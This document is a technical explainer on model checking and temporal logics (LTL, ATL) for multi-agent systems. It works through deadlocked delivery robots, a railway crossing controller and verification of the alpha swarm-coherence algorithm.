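# Checking Whether Multi-Agent Systems Meet Their Goals, and Which Agents Are Responsible When They Fail

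## What it means for a group of agents to meet a goal

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in one environment and the outcome depends on all of them. An agent here is any program, robot or person in a model that chooses its own actions. Examples of multi-agent systems include warehouse fleets and trading programs in a market. The people who build such a system want to know whether it meets the goal they have for it and, if it doesn't, which agent to fix. Computer scientists have worked on such checks since the 1970s, at first for ordinary programs running side by side. The newest systems that need checking are teams of language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as systems in which a large language model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robot actions.

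A run is one complete sequence of states that a system can pass through. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) defines a system by its possible states, a starting state, and a relation that determines which states can follow each state. Because a state can have several successors, a system can have many runs. Pnueli noted that the definition covers programs that control robots as well as programs that process data.

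A trace is the log of a run, and it may leave things out. For a team of language-model agents, it is usually a list of steps. *ASCon* (2026), which presents a model for locating faults in such teams, represents each step by its number, the agent that acted, and text such as a message or tool output.

A specification states precisely what a run, or the whole system, must satisfy. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimal version, in which an objective is a set of runs. A run fulfils the objective if it belongs to the set, and a system fulfils it if all its runs belong. An infinite set of runs can't be listed, so in practice people describe the set with a formula.

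### Two robots at a doorway

Two delivery robots, A and B, stand in a corridor, each with a parcel for the room beyond. The doorway fits only one robot at a time. Each robot passes through four places in order: the corridor, its own waiting spot in front of the door, the doorway, and the room, where it hands over the parcel. At most one robot moves at each step, by one place. To prevent collisions, the designer has given both robots the same rule: wait at the door while the other robot is at its waiting spot or in the doorway. A robot already in the doorway continues into the room. The model also needs the assumption that a robot free to move eventually does so. Pnueli imposed the same condition on programs sharing a computer.

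If A reaches the door and enters before B gets there, A delivers its parcel and B follows. If B arrives before A has entered, each waits because the other is near, and neither moves again.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. The variety in the table below is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single run, and three of its operators will do here:

- G *p*, "always": *p* holds in every state of the run.
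- F *p*, "eventually": *p* holds in some state, now or later.
- G F *p*, "infinitely often": at every point in the run, *p* still lies ahead.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) match these to three kinds of requirement. Safety means that nothing bad happens (G ¬bad, where ¬ means "not"), liveness means that something good happens (F goal), and fairness means that something keeps happening.

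For the robots, *in* means that a robot is in the doorway, *breach* means that it has just entered while the other robot was near, and *delivered* means that its parcel has arrived. The sign ∧ means "and".

| Condition | Formula | A enters before B arrives | Both wait at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots never share the doorway | G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B) | holds | holds |
| A keeps its waiting rule | G ¬breach_A | holds | holds |
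| B keeps its waiting rule | G ¬breach_B | holds | holds |
| A's parcel arrives | F delivered_A | holds | fails |
| Both parcels arrive | F (delivered_A ∧ delivered_B) | holds | fails |

"Infinitely often" matters when the work has no end. Suppose the robots leave the room by another exit, fetch new parcels and come round again. If they get through once but jam on the second round, "A eventually makes a delivery" is true of that run, but "A makes deliveries infinitely often" is false. Pnueli was thinking of operating systems, where halting is abnormal and correctness means answering every incoming request.

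An individual goal is a condition one agent is meant to bring about, and a collective goal is one the group is meant to bring about together. Keeping the waiting rule is an individual goal in the strictest sense, because A can do it whatever B does. The arrival of A's parcel is also A's goal, but it depends partly on what B does. The arrival of both parcels is the group's goal. *Control Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems under Metric Interval Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) gives each agent a formula over facts about itself and gives the team a separate formula over facts about all the agents. In the jam, both robots keep their rules forever and no parcel arrives, so agents can meet every individual rule without meeting the collective goal.

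Agents can also fail to meet goals that are compatible. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021) gives each robot a temporal-logic task and shows that deadlock can occur even when the robots could complete all the tasks together. Its coordination algorithm can miss a solution that exists, and each robot has only local information about its neighbours. Likewise, the robots at the doorway could all pass through in some order, but the waiting rule doesn't always lead them to it.

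Real robots do get stuck like this. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) tests physical robots at doorways, hallways and corridor crossings, and traces deadlocks to symmetry between the robots. Five of the twelve earlier navigation methods it compares prevent collisions but not deadlock. The known remedies all break the symmetry, whether by a random nudge, a keep-right rule, first come first served, or an auction for the right of way. Each has drawbacks. For example, random nudges push robots off their paths, and many of the fixed rules do not work for more than three robots. Chandra and colleagues have each robot adjust its speed before a jam forms, and fall back on an auction in the rare case where the speeds are exactly equal.

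If each robot instead backs away whenever it meets the other, they may keep retreating and returning forever. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this livelock, in which the agents stay active but make no progress, whereas in a deadlock they cannot act at all. Neither parcel arrives in either case, but an alarm that detects only stationary robots would miss the livelock.

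### What "satisfies" can mean

If the collective goal is that both parcels arrive, a given run either meets it or doesn't, but whether the system meets it depends on what the person asking means.

A group of agents usually counts as meeting a goal if it does so on every run. Clarke and colleagues point out that an LTL formula stated about a system implicitly begins with "for all runs". Under the waiting rule, the robots fail this test because of the jam, but they pass the much weaker test of meeting the goal on some run. Branching-time logics, which can mention "all futures" and "some future" explicitly, can also combine the two by requiring that at every point of every run, some continuation still reaches the goal. The robots fail this test too, because once both stand at the door, no continuation permitted by the rule leads to a delivery.

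Without the waiting rule and the assumption about idleness, the robots choose their own actions. A strategy specifies what an agent does in every situation it can distinguish, and a coalition is a set of agents who choose their strategies together. A and B can jointly guarantee both deliveries by having B stay in the corridor until A is through. A alone cannot guarantee even its own delivery, because B might block the doorway. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, is the standard language for claims about what coalitions can guarantee. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls it the dominant one among tools for verifying multi-agent systems. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) extends it so that a formula can express that *n* agents the designer controls can ensure an objective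 against *m* agents the designer does not control.

If each robot instead wants only to deliver its own parcel, we can ask whether their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no single agent gains by changing its own strategy. Two robots jammed by the waiting rule are not in equilibrium, because A could deliver its parcel by driving in while B kept waiting. (If both drove in at once, they would crash.) "A first, then B" is an equilibrium, since both robots deliver their parcels. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) argue that for self-interested agents the relevant runs are those that can arise from equilibria, although they grant that game theory offers other notions of rational choice. In their example, two robots cross a small warehouse grid to opposite corners, and each must move at every step. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both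 there without a crash, because one robot has no safe place to move back and forth while the other passes. In another layout, both robots have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists.

Finally, the goal may only have to hold with at least a given probability. Suppose the waiting rule applies again, and a fair coin decides at each step which robot gets the chance to move. Once the first robot is at the door, the next toss either sends it through or brings the second robot up beside it. Both parcels arrive with probability 1/2, which meets a requirement of 0.4 but not one of 0.9. If the robots start a fresh round every hour, they deliver both parcels in all of the first ten rounds with probability 1/1024, and the probability that they deliver infinitely often is zero. Some probabilistic reading of the goal is hard to avoid with language-model agents because, as Dantas and colleagues stress,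 the model generates its plans stochastically.

### Model checking and counterexamples

Testing the robots with departures a minute apart might never reveal the jam. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, hold that testing and simulation alone are insufficient for autonomous robots. They recommend adding formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. The most automatic of these is model checking, in which a program takes a model, given as a finite graph of states, and a specification, given as a formula, and checks every possible run of the model against the formula. It returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula. Two robots with four places each give sixteen combinations, and under the waiting rule all of them can occur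 except the one with both robots in the doorway, so the checker confirms the safety condition. For "both parcels arrive" it returns a counterexample in which both robots are in the corridor, then A is at the door, then both are at the door and stay there forever. Baier and colleagues call this shape, a finite stem leading into a loop, a lasso. It lets a checker show an endless failure in a few lines.

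Clarke and colleagues call state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible states as components are added, the major problem of the field. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *m* to the power *n* combined states, so ten robots at this doorway give over a million. Also, confirming that the model meets the goal does not guarantee that the real agents will, because they may behave differently from the model.

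*TraceFix* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) applies the method to language-model agents. One agent drafts a protocol for the team, a model checker searches it for deadlocks and similar faults, and the agent revises the draft after each counterexample. On a task in which seven agents write a survey paper, the checker found a run where a central agent finished before another had completed its revisions, which stalled three agents that depended on them. Under identical running conditions, checked protocols cut the share of runs with deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some failures remain because the software that runs the agents blocks messages outside the protocol but does not enforce the order of steps. The checker also does not assess the content of the work, so a team with a verified protocol can still write a poor survey.

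A counterexample shows a run that fails, but it doesn't identify which agent is responsible. In the doorway run, either robot could have waited in the corridor and let the other through. Either could also have broken its rule at the door, and both parcels would have arrived. The mirror-image run, with B at the door first, is an equally valid counterexample, and the search order determines which one the checker returns. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves a similar result for two robots with a symmetric collision constraint: either both are in deadlock or neither is. The designer can fix the deadlock by changing A's rule or B's, and the counterexample gives no reason to prefer one. Baier and colleagues observe that the length of longer counterexamples can also hide the reason for the failure. They compute responsibility for the failure separately, after the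 checker has finished.

### Detecting, explaining, attributing

Detection means establishing that a goal failed. One bad state is enough to show that an "always" condition failed. No finite log can refute an "eventually" condition, because a parcel, for example, might arrive a minute after the log ends. A model checker can refute one by finding a loop in which the goal is never met, but someone watching real robots cannot do this. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* suggests a maximum time that a robot may stand still before the operator presumes a deadlock. Dantas and colleagues instead evaluate formulas on finite traces, so a delivery missing at the end of the trace counts as a failure.

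Explaining a failure means describing how it happened. "Each robot stopped because the other was near" explains the jam completely without blaming anyone. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) treats explanation as a separate task, because an engineer who has a counterexample still has to find the failure within it. One tool it describes uses only the trace and the formula, without the model, and approximates the set of causes so that it is fast enough for interactive use.

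Attribution means naming the agent, and often the step, responsible for a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a failure becomes visible from the decisive error, a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the doorway example, the alarm may go off ten minutes after the decisive errors. A's arrival, B's arrival and either robot's decision to wait all count as decisive errors under this definition, and the paper allows that a failed run may contain several.

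*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, defines a failure as inevitable once every feasible continuation fails, and it assigns responsibility to the agent that acted at the failure step. If that step is the first at which failure was inevitable, the robot that arrived second at the doorway is responsible, although it broke no rule. Neither definition allows for blaming the designer, who gave both robots the same rule, because both assign responsibility only to agents in the system.

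## What a train and a gate controller can guarantee

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express claims such as "robot A cannot guarantee its own delivery". *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, illustrates it with a model of a train that asks to enter a railway crossing and a controller that decides whether to let it in. The model is small enough to check by hand.

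Earlier temporal logics suit closed systems, where nothing outside the model affects what happens. The gate controller is an open system, because what happens at the crossing depends partly on trains that the controller's designer does not control. The designer wants to know whether the controller can guarantee the goal however the trains behave. Neither "on every run" nor "on some run" expresses that question.

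### The crossing and three claims about it

The model has four states, and in each of them only one of the two agents has a choice.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Away | train | Away (stay outside), Requesting (ask to enter) |
| Requesting | controller | Cleared (grant), Away (deny), Requesting (delay) |
| Cleared | train | Inside (enter), Away (give up the permission) |
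| Inside | controller | Inside (keep the crossing closed to others), Away (reopen it) |

Reopening the crossing puts the train outside again, so the controller can always empty the crossing in one step.

For a coalition A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true in a state if the members of A can each choose a strategy so that φ holds on every run that can follow, whatever the other agents do. A strategy picks a move for each possible history of states. The coalition commits to its strategies first, so they have to work against every possible response.

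In the formulas below, *in* is true in Inside, *out* is true in the other three states, *grant* is true in Cleared, and → means "implies". The sign ∅ stands for the empty coalition, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G means "in every state of every run".

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Before granting permission, the controller alone can keep the train out | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G out) |
| A train that is away cannot force its way in | ¬⟨⟨train⟩⟩ F in, evaluated in Away |
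| Whenever the train is out, the two together can get it in | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G (out → ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ F in) |

The first claim would be false without its condition about the grant, because once the train has permission, it can enter at the next step and the controller cannot stop it.

"On every run" and "on some run" are the two extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. An empty coalition restricts no agent's choices, so every run remains possible and the goal has to hold on all of them. A coalition of all the agents can bring about any run, so the goal has to hold on only one. With only two agents, the third claim therefore means "some run takes the train in". If a second train joined the model, the two statements would no longer be equivalent, since the second train might keep the crossing occupied.

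Older branching-time logics can express that whenever the train is out, some run keeps it out forever. This is true of the crossing but doesn't specify who can make it happen. Alur and colleagues replace it with the claims that the controller can keep out a train that has no permission, and that the train can stay out whatever the controller does. They make the same point about the protocol that keeps memory consistent across the processors of the Gigamax computer. Its published specification required that, at every point, a processor could read and write on some run. This ensures access only if all the processors cooperate. Replacing "some run" with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ changes the requirement to say that processor *a* can get access no matter what the others do.

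### How the algorithm finds the answer

To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Put all the goal states into a set.
2. Add every state from which A can force the next step to land in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In general, A can force the next state to be in the set if its members have moves that lead there whatever moves the others make. When the agents take turns, at least one successor must be in the set if a member of A chooses the move, and every successor must be in the set if another agent chooses.

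When the train and the controller act together with Inside as the goal, the algorithm adds Cleared in the first round, because the train can enter from there. It adds Requesting in the second, because the controller can grant permission, and Away in the third, because the train can ask for it. All four states are now in the set, which proves the third claim.

For the train alone, the first round adds Cleared as before. The second round adds nothing. In Requesting, the controller chooses and could deny or delay the request. Away leads only to itself or Requesting, and neither is in the set. The algorithm stops with only Cleared and Inside in the set. Away is not in it, which proves the second claim.

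| Coalition | States from which it can guarantee F in |
|---|---|
| nobody ("on every run") | Inside |
| controller | Inside |
| train | Cleared, Inside |
| train and controller ("on some run") | all four |

After *n* rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the coalition can force the goal within *n* steps. Since the model is finite, the algorithm must stop. It also gives the coalition a strategy, because each new state comes with a move that leads one round closer to the goal. That strategy depends only on the current state, so in ATL an agent that can see everything gains nothing from remembering earlier states.

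For an "always" goal, the algorithm instead starts with all the states where the condition holds and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition cannot keep the next step inside the set. To check whether the controller can keep the train out, it starts with Away, Requesting and Cleared. It removes Cleared, from which the train could enter, and then stops. Away stays because both its successors are in the set, and Requesting stays because the controller can deny the request. The remaining states are exactly those where the train is out and has no permission. To finish checking the first claim, the algorithm labels these states and uses the label to evaluate the rest of the formula. It evaluates all nested formulas this way, from the inside out.

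Alur and colleagues prove that the time needed to check a formula grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. The crossing has nine transitions, but a realistic model can have vastly more because of state explosion, which the robot-swarm case covers.

ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. A goal such as "A can ensure that deliveries happen infinitely often" needs two, G and F, so it belongs to ATL*, a larger language that allows any LTL formula in that position. The time needed to check an ATL* formula can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. For formulas below a fixed length, it is still polynomial in the size of the model, which helps because models tend to be far larger than formulas.

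### What a "no" proves

The train's "no" in Away means that none of its strategies gets it inside whatever the controller does. But if the controller grants the first request, the train is inside after three steps.

In this model, whenever the train cannot guarantee that it will get in, the controller can keep it out. The train can guarantee entry from Cleared and Inside, and the controller can keep it out from the other two states, Away and Requesting. Alur and colleagues note that when agents take turns, the agents outside a coalition can always jointly prevent any goal that the coalition cannot guarantee.

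When agents move simultaneously, the second conclusion no longer follows. Suppose the line forks, and the train picks the left or right track at the same moment as the controller sets the switch. The train gets through only if the two choices match. The train cannot guarantee a match, and the controller cannot guarantee a mismatch, so the checker returns "no" for both. This is a railway version of a two-player example in the ATL paper.

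A negative answer also depends on what the model assumes about the other agents. Alur and colleagues add a condition called strong fairness, under which a controller with infinitely many chances to grant a request must do so infinitely often. The train can then guarantee its entry by asking again after every denial. Weak fairness would not give the train this guarantee, because it only obliges the controller to grant a request if the chance to do so stays open without interruption. The controller could not delay forever, but it could still deny every request, since each denial sends the train back to Away, where there is no request to grant.

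Someone who learns that a coalition can't guarantee a goal might also accept a high enough probability of reaching it. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends a relative of ATL so that a formula can require a coalition to be able to bring about a result at the next step with at least a given probability, such as 0.9. At the fork, a train that tosses a fair coin matches the switch with probability 1/2 whatever the controller does. The train can't guarantee more, because the controller could toss a coin too.

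All of these checks allow for the worst behaviour from every agent outside the coalition. That is right for a safety claim about the controller, which must hold however the train behaves. But it is a harsh test of whether a train will get through in practice, because real controllers are usually meant to let trains pass. In the file-sharing case, each agent pursues its own goal.

### Agents that see only part of the state

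So far every agent has known which state the system is in. In a modified version of the fork, the controller sets the switch first and the train chooses afterwards. A train that can see the switch guarantees its passage by matching it. If the train cannot see the switch, it cannot tell the states "set left" and "set right" apart. Each state has a winning move, but the train does not know which move it is.

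A strategy for such an agent must therefore be uniform, meaning that it chooses the same move in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. Without this requirement, the checker would accept "take whichever track is open" as a strategy for the train, even though the train cannot tell which track is open. A uniform strategy has the train take the same track in both states, and the controller may have opened the other one.

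Memory now affects what the train can guarantee. Suppose a signal briefly shows the direction of the switch and then goes dark before the train reaches the fork. The train can guarantee its passage if it remembers the signal, but not if it is memoryless, meaning that it acts only on what it sees at the moment.

How hard the checking problem is depends heavily on these assumptions:

| What the agents can see | What their strategies can use | Difficulty of checking ATL |
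|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Full history (no advantage over the current state) | Polynomial time |
| Part of the state | Current observation only | PSPACE |
| Part of the state, one agent acting alone | Full history of observations | Exponential time |
| Part of the state, several agents in a coalition | Full history of observations | Undecidable |

Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, take the PSPACE result from earlier work. It means that the checker needs storage that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need a very long time. In principle, the checker can try every memoryless strategy, because there are finitely many.

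Agents with memory have infinitely many possible strategies. Alur and colleagues show that a checker can still handle a single agent by rebuilding the game from that agent's point of view and solving the rebuilt game as if the agent could see everything. This does not work for a coalition, whose members may each see something different. Alur and colleagues credit Mihalis Yannakakis with the result that the problem is undecidable for coalitions, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every model and every formula. This holds even when the agents take turns, though a checker may still settle many individual models.

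This limit is awkward because, as Ferrando and Malvone observe, multi-agent systems usually have partial information, and some goals can't be achieved without memory.

### MCMAS

MCMAS is a model checker built for multi-agent systems. Its input is a program in a language called ISPL, which describes what logicians call an interpreted system. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, set out the parts of such a system. Each agent has:

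- a set of local states, which are private to it;
- a set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions available to it in each situation;
- a transition function, which gives its next local state once all the agents have acted.

A special agent called the environment holds whatever the others can observe. The user also specifies the possible starting states, the states in which each basic fact is true, and the formula to check. For the crossing, the environment could record the request and the permission, and the train's protocol would allow "enter" only when the environment shows a permission. The formula counts as satisfied only if it holds in every starting state.

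In the definition that Jha and colleagues use, an agent's strategy depends only on the agent's own local state and the environment's, so the agent acts on partial information and has no memory of earlier states. If the designer wants a train to remember the signal, the train's local state must record it. Jha and colleagues apply the definition to debate, which they model as two agents who attack each other's arguments in turn. They use a variant of MCMAS to check whether the proponent of a claim has a winning strategy.

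### Partial answers to an undecidable question

Ferrando and Malvone check what they can in advance and monitor the rest while the system runs. Their tool first cuts the model into smaller pieces in which every agent can tell all the states apart. It then makes a pessimistic and an optimistic version of each piece. In the pessimistic version, any step out of the piece leads to a dead end where no basic fact is true, so a coalition that can guarantee its goal there can also do so in the full model. In the optimistic version, every basic fact is true in the dead end, so a coalition that can't guarantee its goal there can't do so in the full model. The tool translates the pieces into ISPL and checks them with MCMAS.

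The tool removes the ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators from the rest of the formula and builds a monitor for it, a program that reads the events of a run as they occur. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the remaining formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

One run contains little information about which agents could have forced it. If a monitor detects a train passing the fork, this proves that the train and the controller can achieve it together, but not that the train could have done so alone, which may have been the original question. Ferrando and Malvone acknowledge that they substitute what all the agents can do together for the original question, and argue that this suits systems such as robot swarms, whose members all want the same thing. A "false" verdict proves even less, only that at least one run violates the goal. Their soundness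 theorem takes "false" to mean that the agents cannot achieve the goal even if they all work together. This doesn't follow, because a train that enters the crossing violates "always out" even when the train and the controller could have kept it out together.

The researchers tested the tool on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each level of information, from agents that see everything to agents that see nothing. It reached a verdict other than "unknown" more than 80% of the time, with no notable difference between the levels. That figure includes verdicts about all the agents together, so the tool settles the user's question less often than that. Checking in advance took about 70% of the running time when the agents saw nearly everything. When they saw nothing, monitoring took about 90%, because the tool had cut the model into many small pieces and had to run monitors for each. The researchers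 warn that success depends on the shape of the models and that no collection of realistic ones exists to test on.

Another approach is to allow more answers than "yes" and "no". Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, develop a version of ATL* whose formulas can take more than two values. The values can be degrees, as when drones over a city report an area as highly polluted, slightly polluted or clean, or they can include "unknown" and "inconsistent". They translate each problem into ordinary yes-or-no problems that an existing tool such as MCMAS can handle. They prove that the computation needed grows only linearly with the number of values, and that their results also hold under partial information. They also implemented the translation and tested it on the drone scenario.

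This does not make the undecidable problem decidable, but a third value lets a checker return "unknown" when it can't find the answer. Jamroga and colleagues point to earlier work that uses "unknown" in this way. If a coalition couldn't guarantee its goal even with full sight of the state, then it can't with partial sight, and the answer is a definite "no". If it can guarantee the goal while remembering only the last few observations, then it can with a full memory, and the answer is a definite "yes". If neither test settles the question, the answer is "unknown". This happens at the fork with the hidden switch, because the train would succeed if it could see the switch, but no amount of memory helps when it can't. The true answer is "no", but a checker with only these two tests would return "unknown".

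## Whether a robot swarm stays together

The railway crossing has four states, but a model of three simple robots on a small grid can have eight million. This state explosion is one reason robot swarms are hard to check. A swarm is a group of robots, usually identical, that each follow a simple rule. The swarm's behaviour results from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings, and nobody programs it directly, so a designer who knows the rule for one robot can't easily predict what the swarm will do.

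One much-studied rule is the alpha algorithm, which Nembrini described in a doctoral thesis in 2005. It is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot does the following:

- It drives straight ahead by default, regularly sends out an "Are you there?" message, and counts the robots that answer.
- If the count falls below a threshold α, it assumes that it is leaving the swarm and turns around.
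- When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction. This keeps the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues write the collective goal as G F con_i for every robot *i*, where con_i means that robot *i* has at least α others in range. A robot may lose contact with the swarm, but it must always regain it later. The robots all follow the same rule rather than choosing strategies, so verification checks whether the formula holds on every run.

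The formula is weaker than "the swarm stays together". With α = 1, four robots could split into two pairs that drive apart forever, and every robot would still count as connected. Dixon and colleagues accept this because they check only two or three robots, which are too few to split this way.

### From robots to squares on a grid

Real robots move through continuous space, which gives infinitely many states. Dixon and colleagues replace the space with a square grid that wraps around, so a robot leaving at the top comes back in at the bottom. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and detects robots in the eight squares around it. It is either in forward mode or in coherence mode, in which it tries to get back to the swarm. A robot moves sideways if another robot occupies the square ahead, or backwards if both sides are blocked too.

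In the grid model, a robot's step, collision-avoidance range and radio range are all one square, whereas for real robots the step is usually the shortest and the radio range the longest. The model also omits the unreliable reception at the edge of radio range. Because the grid wraps around, robots that would have driven apart forever on open ground can meet again, so Dixon and colleagues use grids of at least 5×5.

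Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, object that such models leave out physical motion, which may produce the swarm's behaviour. They model robots that gradually synchronise their flashing lights as hybrid automata, which combine a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously. However, no program can decide, for every hybrid automaton, which states it can reach. Tools therefore compute a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If the set contains no bad state, the system is safe, but if it does contain one, the system may still be safe because that state may be unreachable.

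A grid model also needs a rule about who moves when. Dixon and colleagues try four such rules, with α = 1, in the model checker NuSMV:

| Who moves when | Two robots, 5×5 to 8×8 | Three robots, 5×5 and 6×6 |
|---|---|---|
| All robots at once (synchrony) | holds, under 1 second | fails, under an hour on 5×5, longer on 6×6 |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | fails, under 2 minutes | fails, over an hour |
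| One at a time, each once per round, in any order | fails, under 2 minutes | fails, over an hour |
| Any order and any speed, but no robot stops forever | fails, under 2 minutes | fails, over an hour |

### How the third robot gets lost

In the counterexample for three synchronous robots on the 5×5 grid, robots 1 and 2 start one behind the other, facing north, and robot 3 starts beside robot 1, facing south. After one step, robot 3 is two rows away from robot 1 and out of range. It turns around and follows the others north, but all three robots move one square per step, so the gap of two rows never closes. Five steps later they are back in the same squares, and the loop repeats forever.

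Every robot follows its rule throughout. Robots 1 and 2 don't react to the loss because each still has the other in range, and α = 1 requires only one neighbour. The run doesn't depend on the wrap-around. Dixon and colleagues prove that any synchronous failing run of this kind has a counterpart on every larger grid, so using a larger grid would not fix the algorithm.

Two obvious repairs also fail. Doubling the radio range to two squares still lets one robot trail behind a pair. Setting α to 2 makes a robot react unless both of the others are in range, but the checker finds a run in which all three end up driving north in coherence mode, never close enough together for any of them to count as connected.

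Nembrini had already identified the weakness. If a single connection links a robot or group to the rest of the swarm and that connection breaks, the robots on the other side may still have enough neighbours to carry on as before. Nembrini's later beta algorithm deals with this. Model checking confirmed this known flaw and produced an exact scenario that an engineer can replay. Dixon and colleagues fed the starting positions from their synchronous counterexamples into a separate simulation and saw a run of the same form each time.

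### Why the verdict depends on the model

Whether two robots stay together can depend only on the timing rule. Suppose both are driving north in neighbouring columns, one of them a row ahead. If they move simultaneously, they stay together forever. If they take turns, the front robot may move first, which puts it two rows ahead and out of range. The rear robot would catch up if it kept driving north, but its rule makes it turn around and drive south. Because taking turns also delays the robots' response to the gap, the front robot turns around only after the rear one has, and both then drive south forever without meeting.

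Dixon and colleagues initially expected the last rule in the table, which has varying speeds, to be the most realistic. They chose synchrony instead because real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react at nearly the same moment. This argument is plausible, but they made it after seeing which model gave believable runs, so the positive result for two robots is less independent of what they already knew about the real ones.

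Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, reject synchrony because it lets two robots swap squares by driving through each other. Such a swap happens in one of the counterexamples that Dixon and colleagues print for the longer radio range, but not in the 5×5 run above. In Antuña and colleagues' own model, each robot remembers how many others it was last connected to and has an explicit mechanism for avoiding collisions. With fixed turns on a 5×5 grid, two robots meet the goal in this model but fail in the older one.

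Here the timing is the same in both models, so the difference must come from how they encode the robots' behaviour. Antuña and colleagues believe their version is closer to the algorithm's intention, but they do not say which detail changes the result or whether either model is wrong. With three robots on the 5×5 grid, both models fail. Their model passes with three robots on smaller grids, but this proves little. On a 3×3 grid that wraps around, for example, every square is next to every other, so no robot can get lost.

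### Counting the states

On an *n*×*n* grid, a robot can be in *n*² squares, face four ways and be in two modes. That makes 8*n*² states for one robot and (8*n*²)^*r* for *r* robots. On the 5×5 grid:

| Robots | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8,000,000 |
| 10 | about 10²³ |

Enlarging the grid adds far fewer states to the model than adding another robot. With three robots, going from a 5×5 grid to 6×6 only triples the number of states. Some timing rules add more states, because the model must record which robots have already moved. If three robots on an 8×8 grid take turns in any order, the model has 2.8 billion states. By comparison, simulations of the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots.

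Many of these states are equivalent, because a formation heading north in one corner of the grid behaves the same way as the same formation heading east in another. Antuña and colleagues use this symmetry by fixing the square and heading of one reference robot and recording the others relative to it. When the reference robot moves north, the model moves all the others one square south. In principle, this divides the number of states by 4*n*², which is 256 on an 8×8 grid. For three robots moving in any order and at any speed on that grid, it reduced the number of reachable states from 68 million to half a million.

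Checking three robots on a 6×6 grid took 7 minutes instead of almost 10 hours, and the largest grid Antuña and colleagues could check with three robots grew from 8×8 to 16×16. They reran the older model in this form and got the same verdicts, which suggests that the shortcut left out nothing that affects them.

With a fourth robot, the check on a 6×6 grid still did not finish within the researchers' five-day limit. They then restricted the starting positions, and the checker found a counterexample. A restricted search can find failures but cannot rule them out, because the swarm might fail from one of the excluded starting positions.

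### Swarms of any size

The designer of a swarm may not know how many robots it will have, and some may drop out along the way. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, look for one verdict that covers every size, which is known as parameterised model checking. The problem is undecidable in general, but their method settles some cases:

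1. Keep as individuals only the robots that the formula mentions. For the connectivity goal one is enough, because the robots are identical.
2. Replace all the others with a single abstract agent. It records which states at least one of them is in, but not how many are in each, so it stays finite however large the swarm is.
3. If the goal holds in this reduced system, it holds for every larger swarm.
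4. If it fails, the failure may be an artefact, because the reduced system allows runs that no actual swarm can produce. The tool then searches for a cutoff, a number of robots from which the verdict never changes again.

To show that *c* is a cutoff, the tool checks that a swarm of *c* robots can match what *c* − 1 individual robots and the abstract agent can do together. If so, it only needs to check swarms of up to *c* robots.

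For the alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid, the cutoff is three robots. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking a swarm of that size took 15 seconds. A swarm of two meets the goal but a swarm of three does not, so no larger swarm meets it either. Checking sizes one by one would never have established this, because checking five robots took 197 seconds and checking seven exceeded the time limit.

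Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2, but two robots on their own count as connected in their results, so their threshold seems to correspond to one neighbour as Dixon and colleagues define it. Their robots all start on the same square and have no collision avoidance. With only one robot per square, a 5×5 grid could hold at most 25 robots, so the result could not cover swarms of every size.

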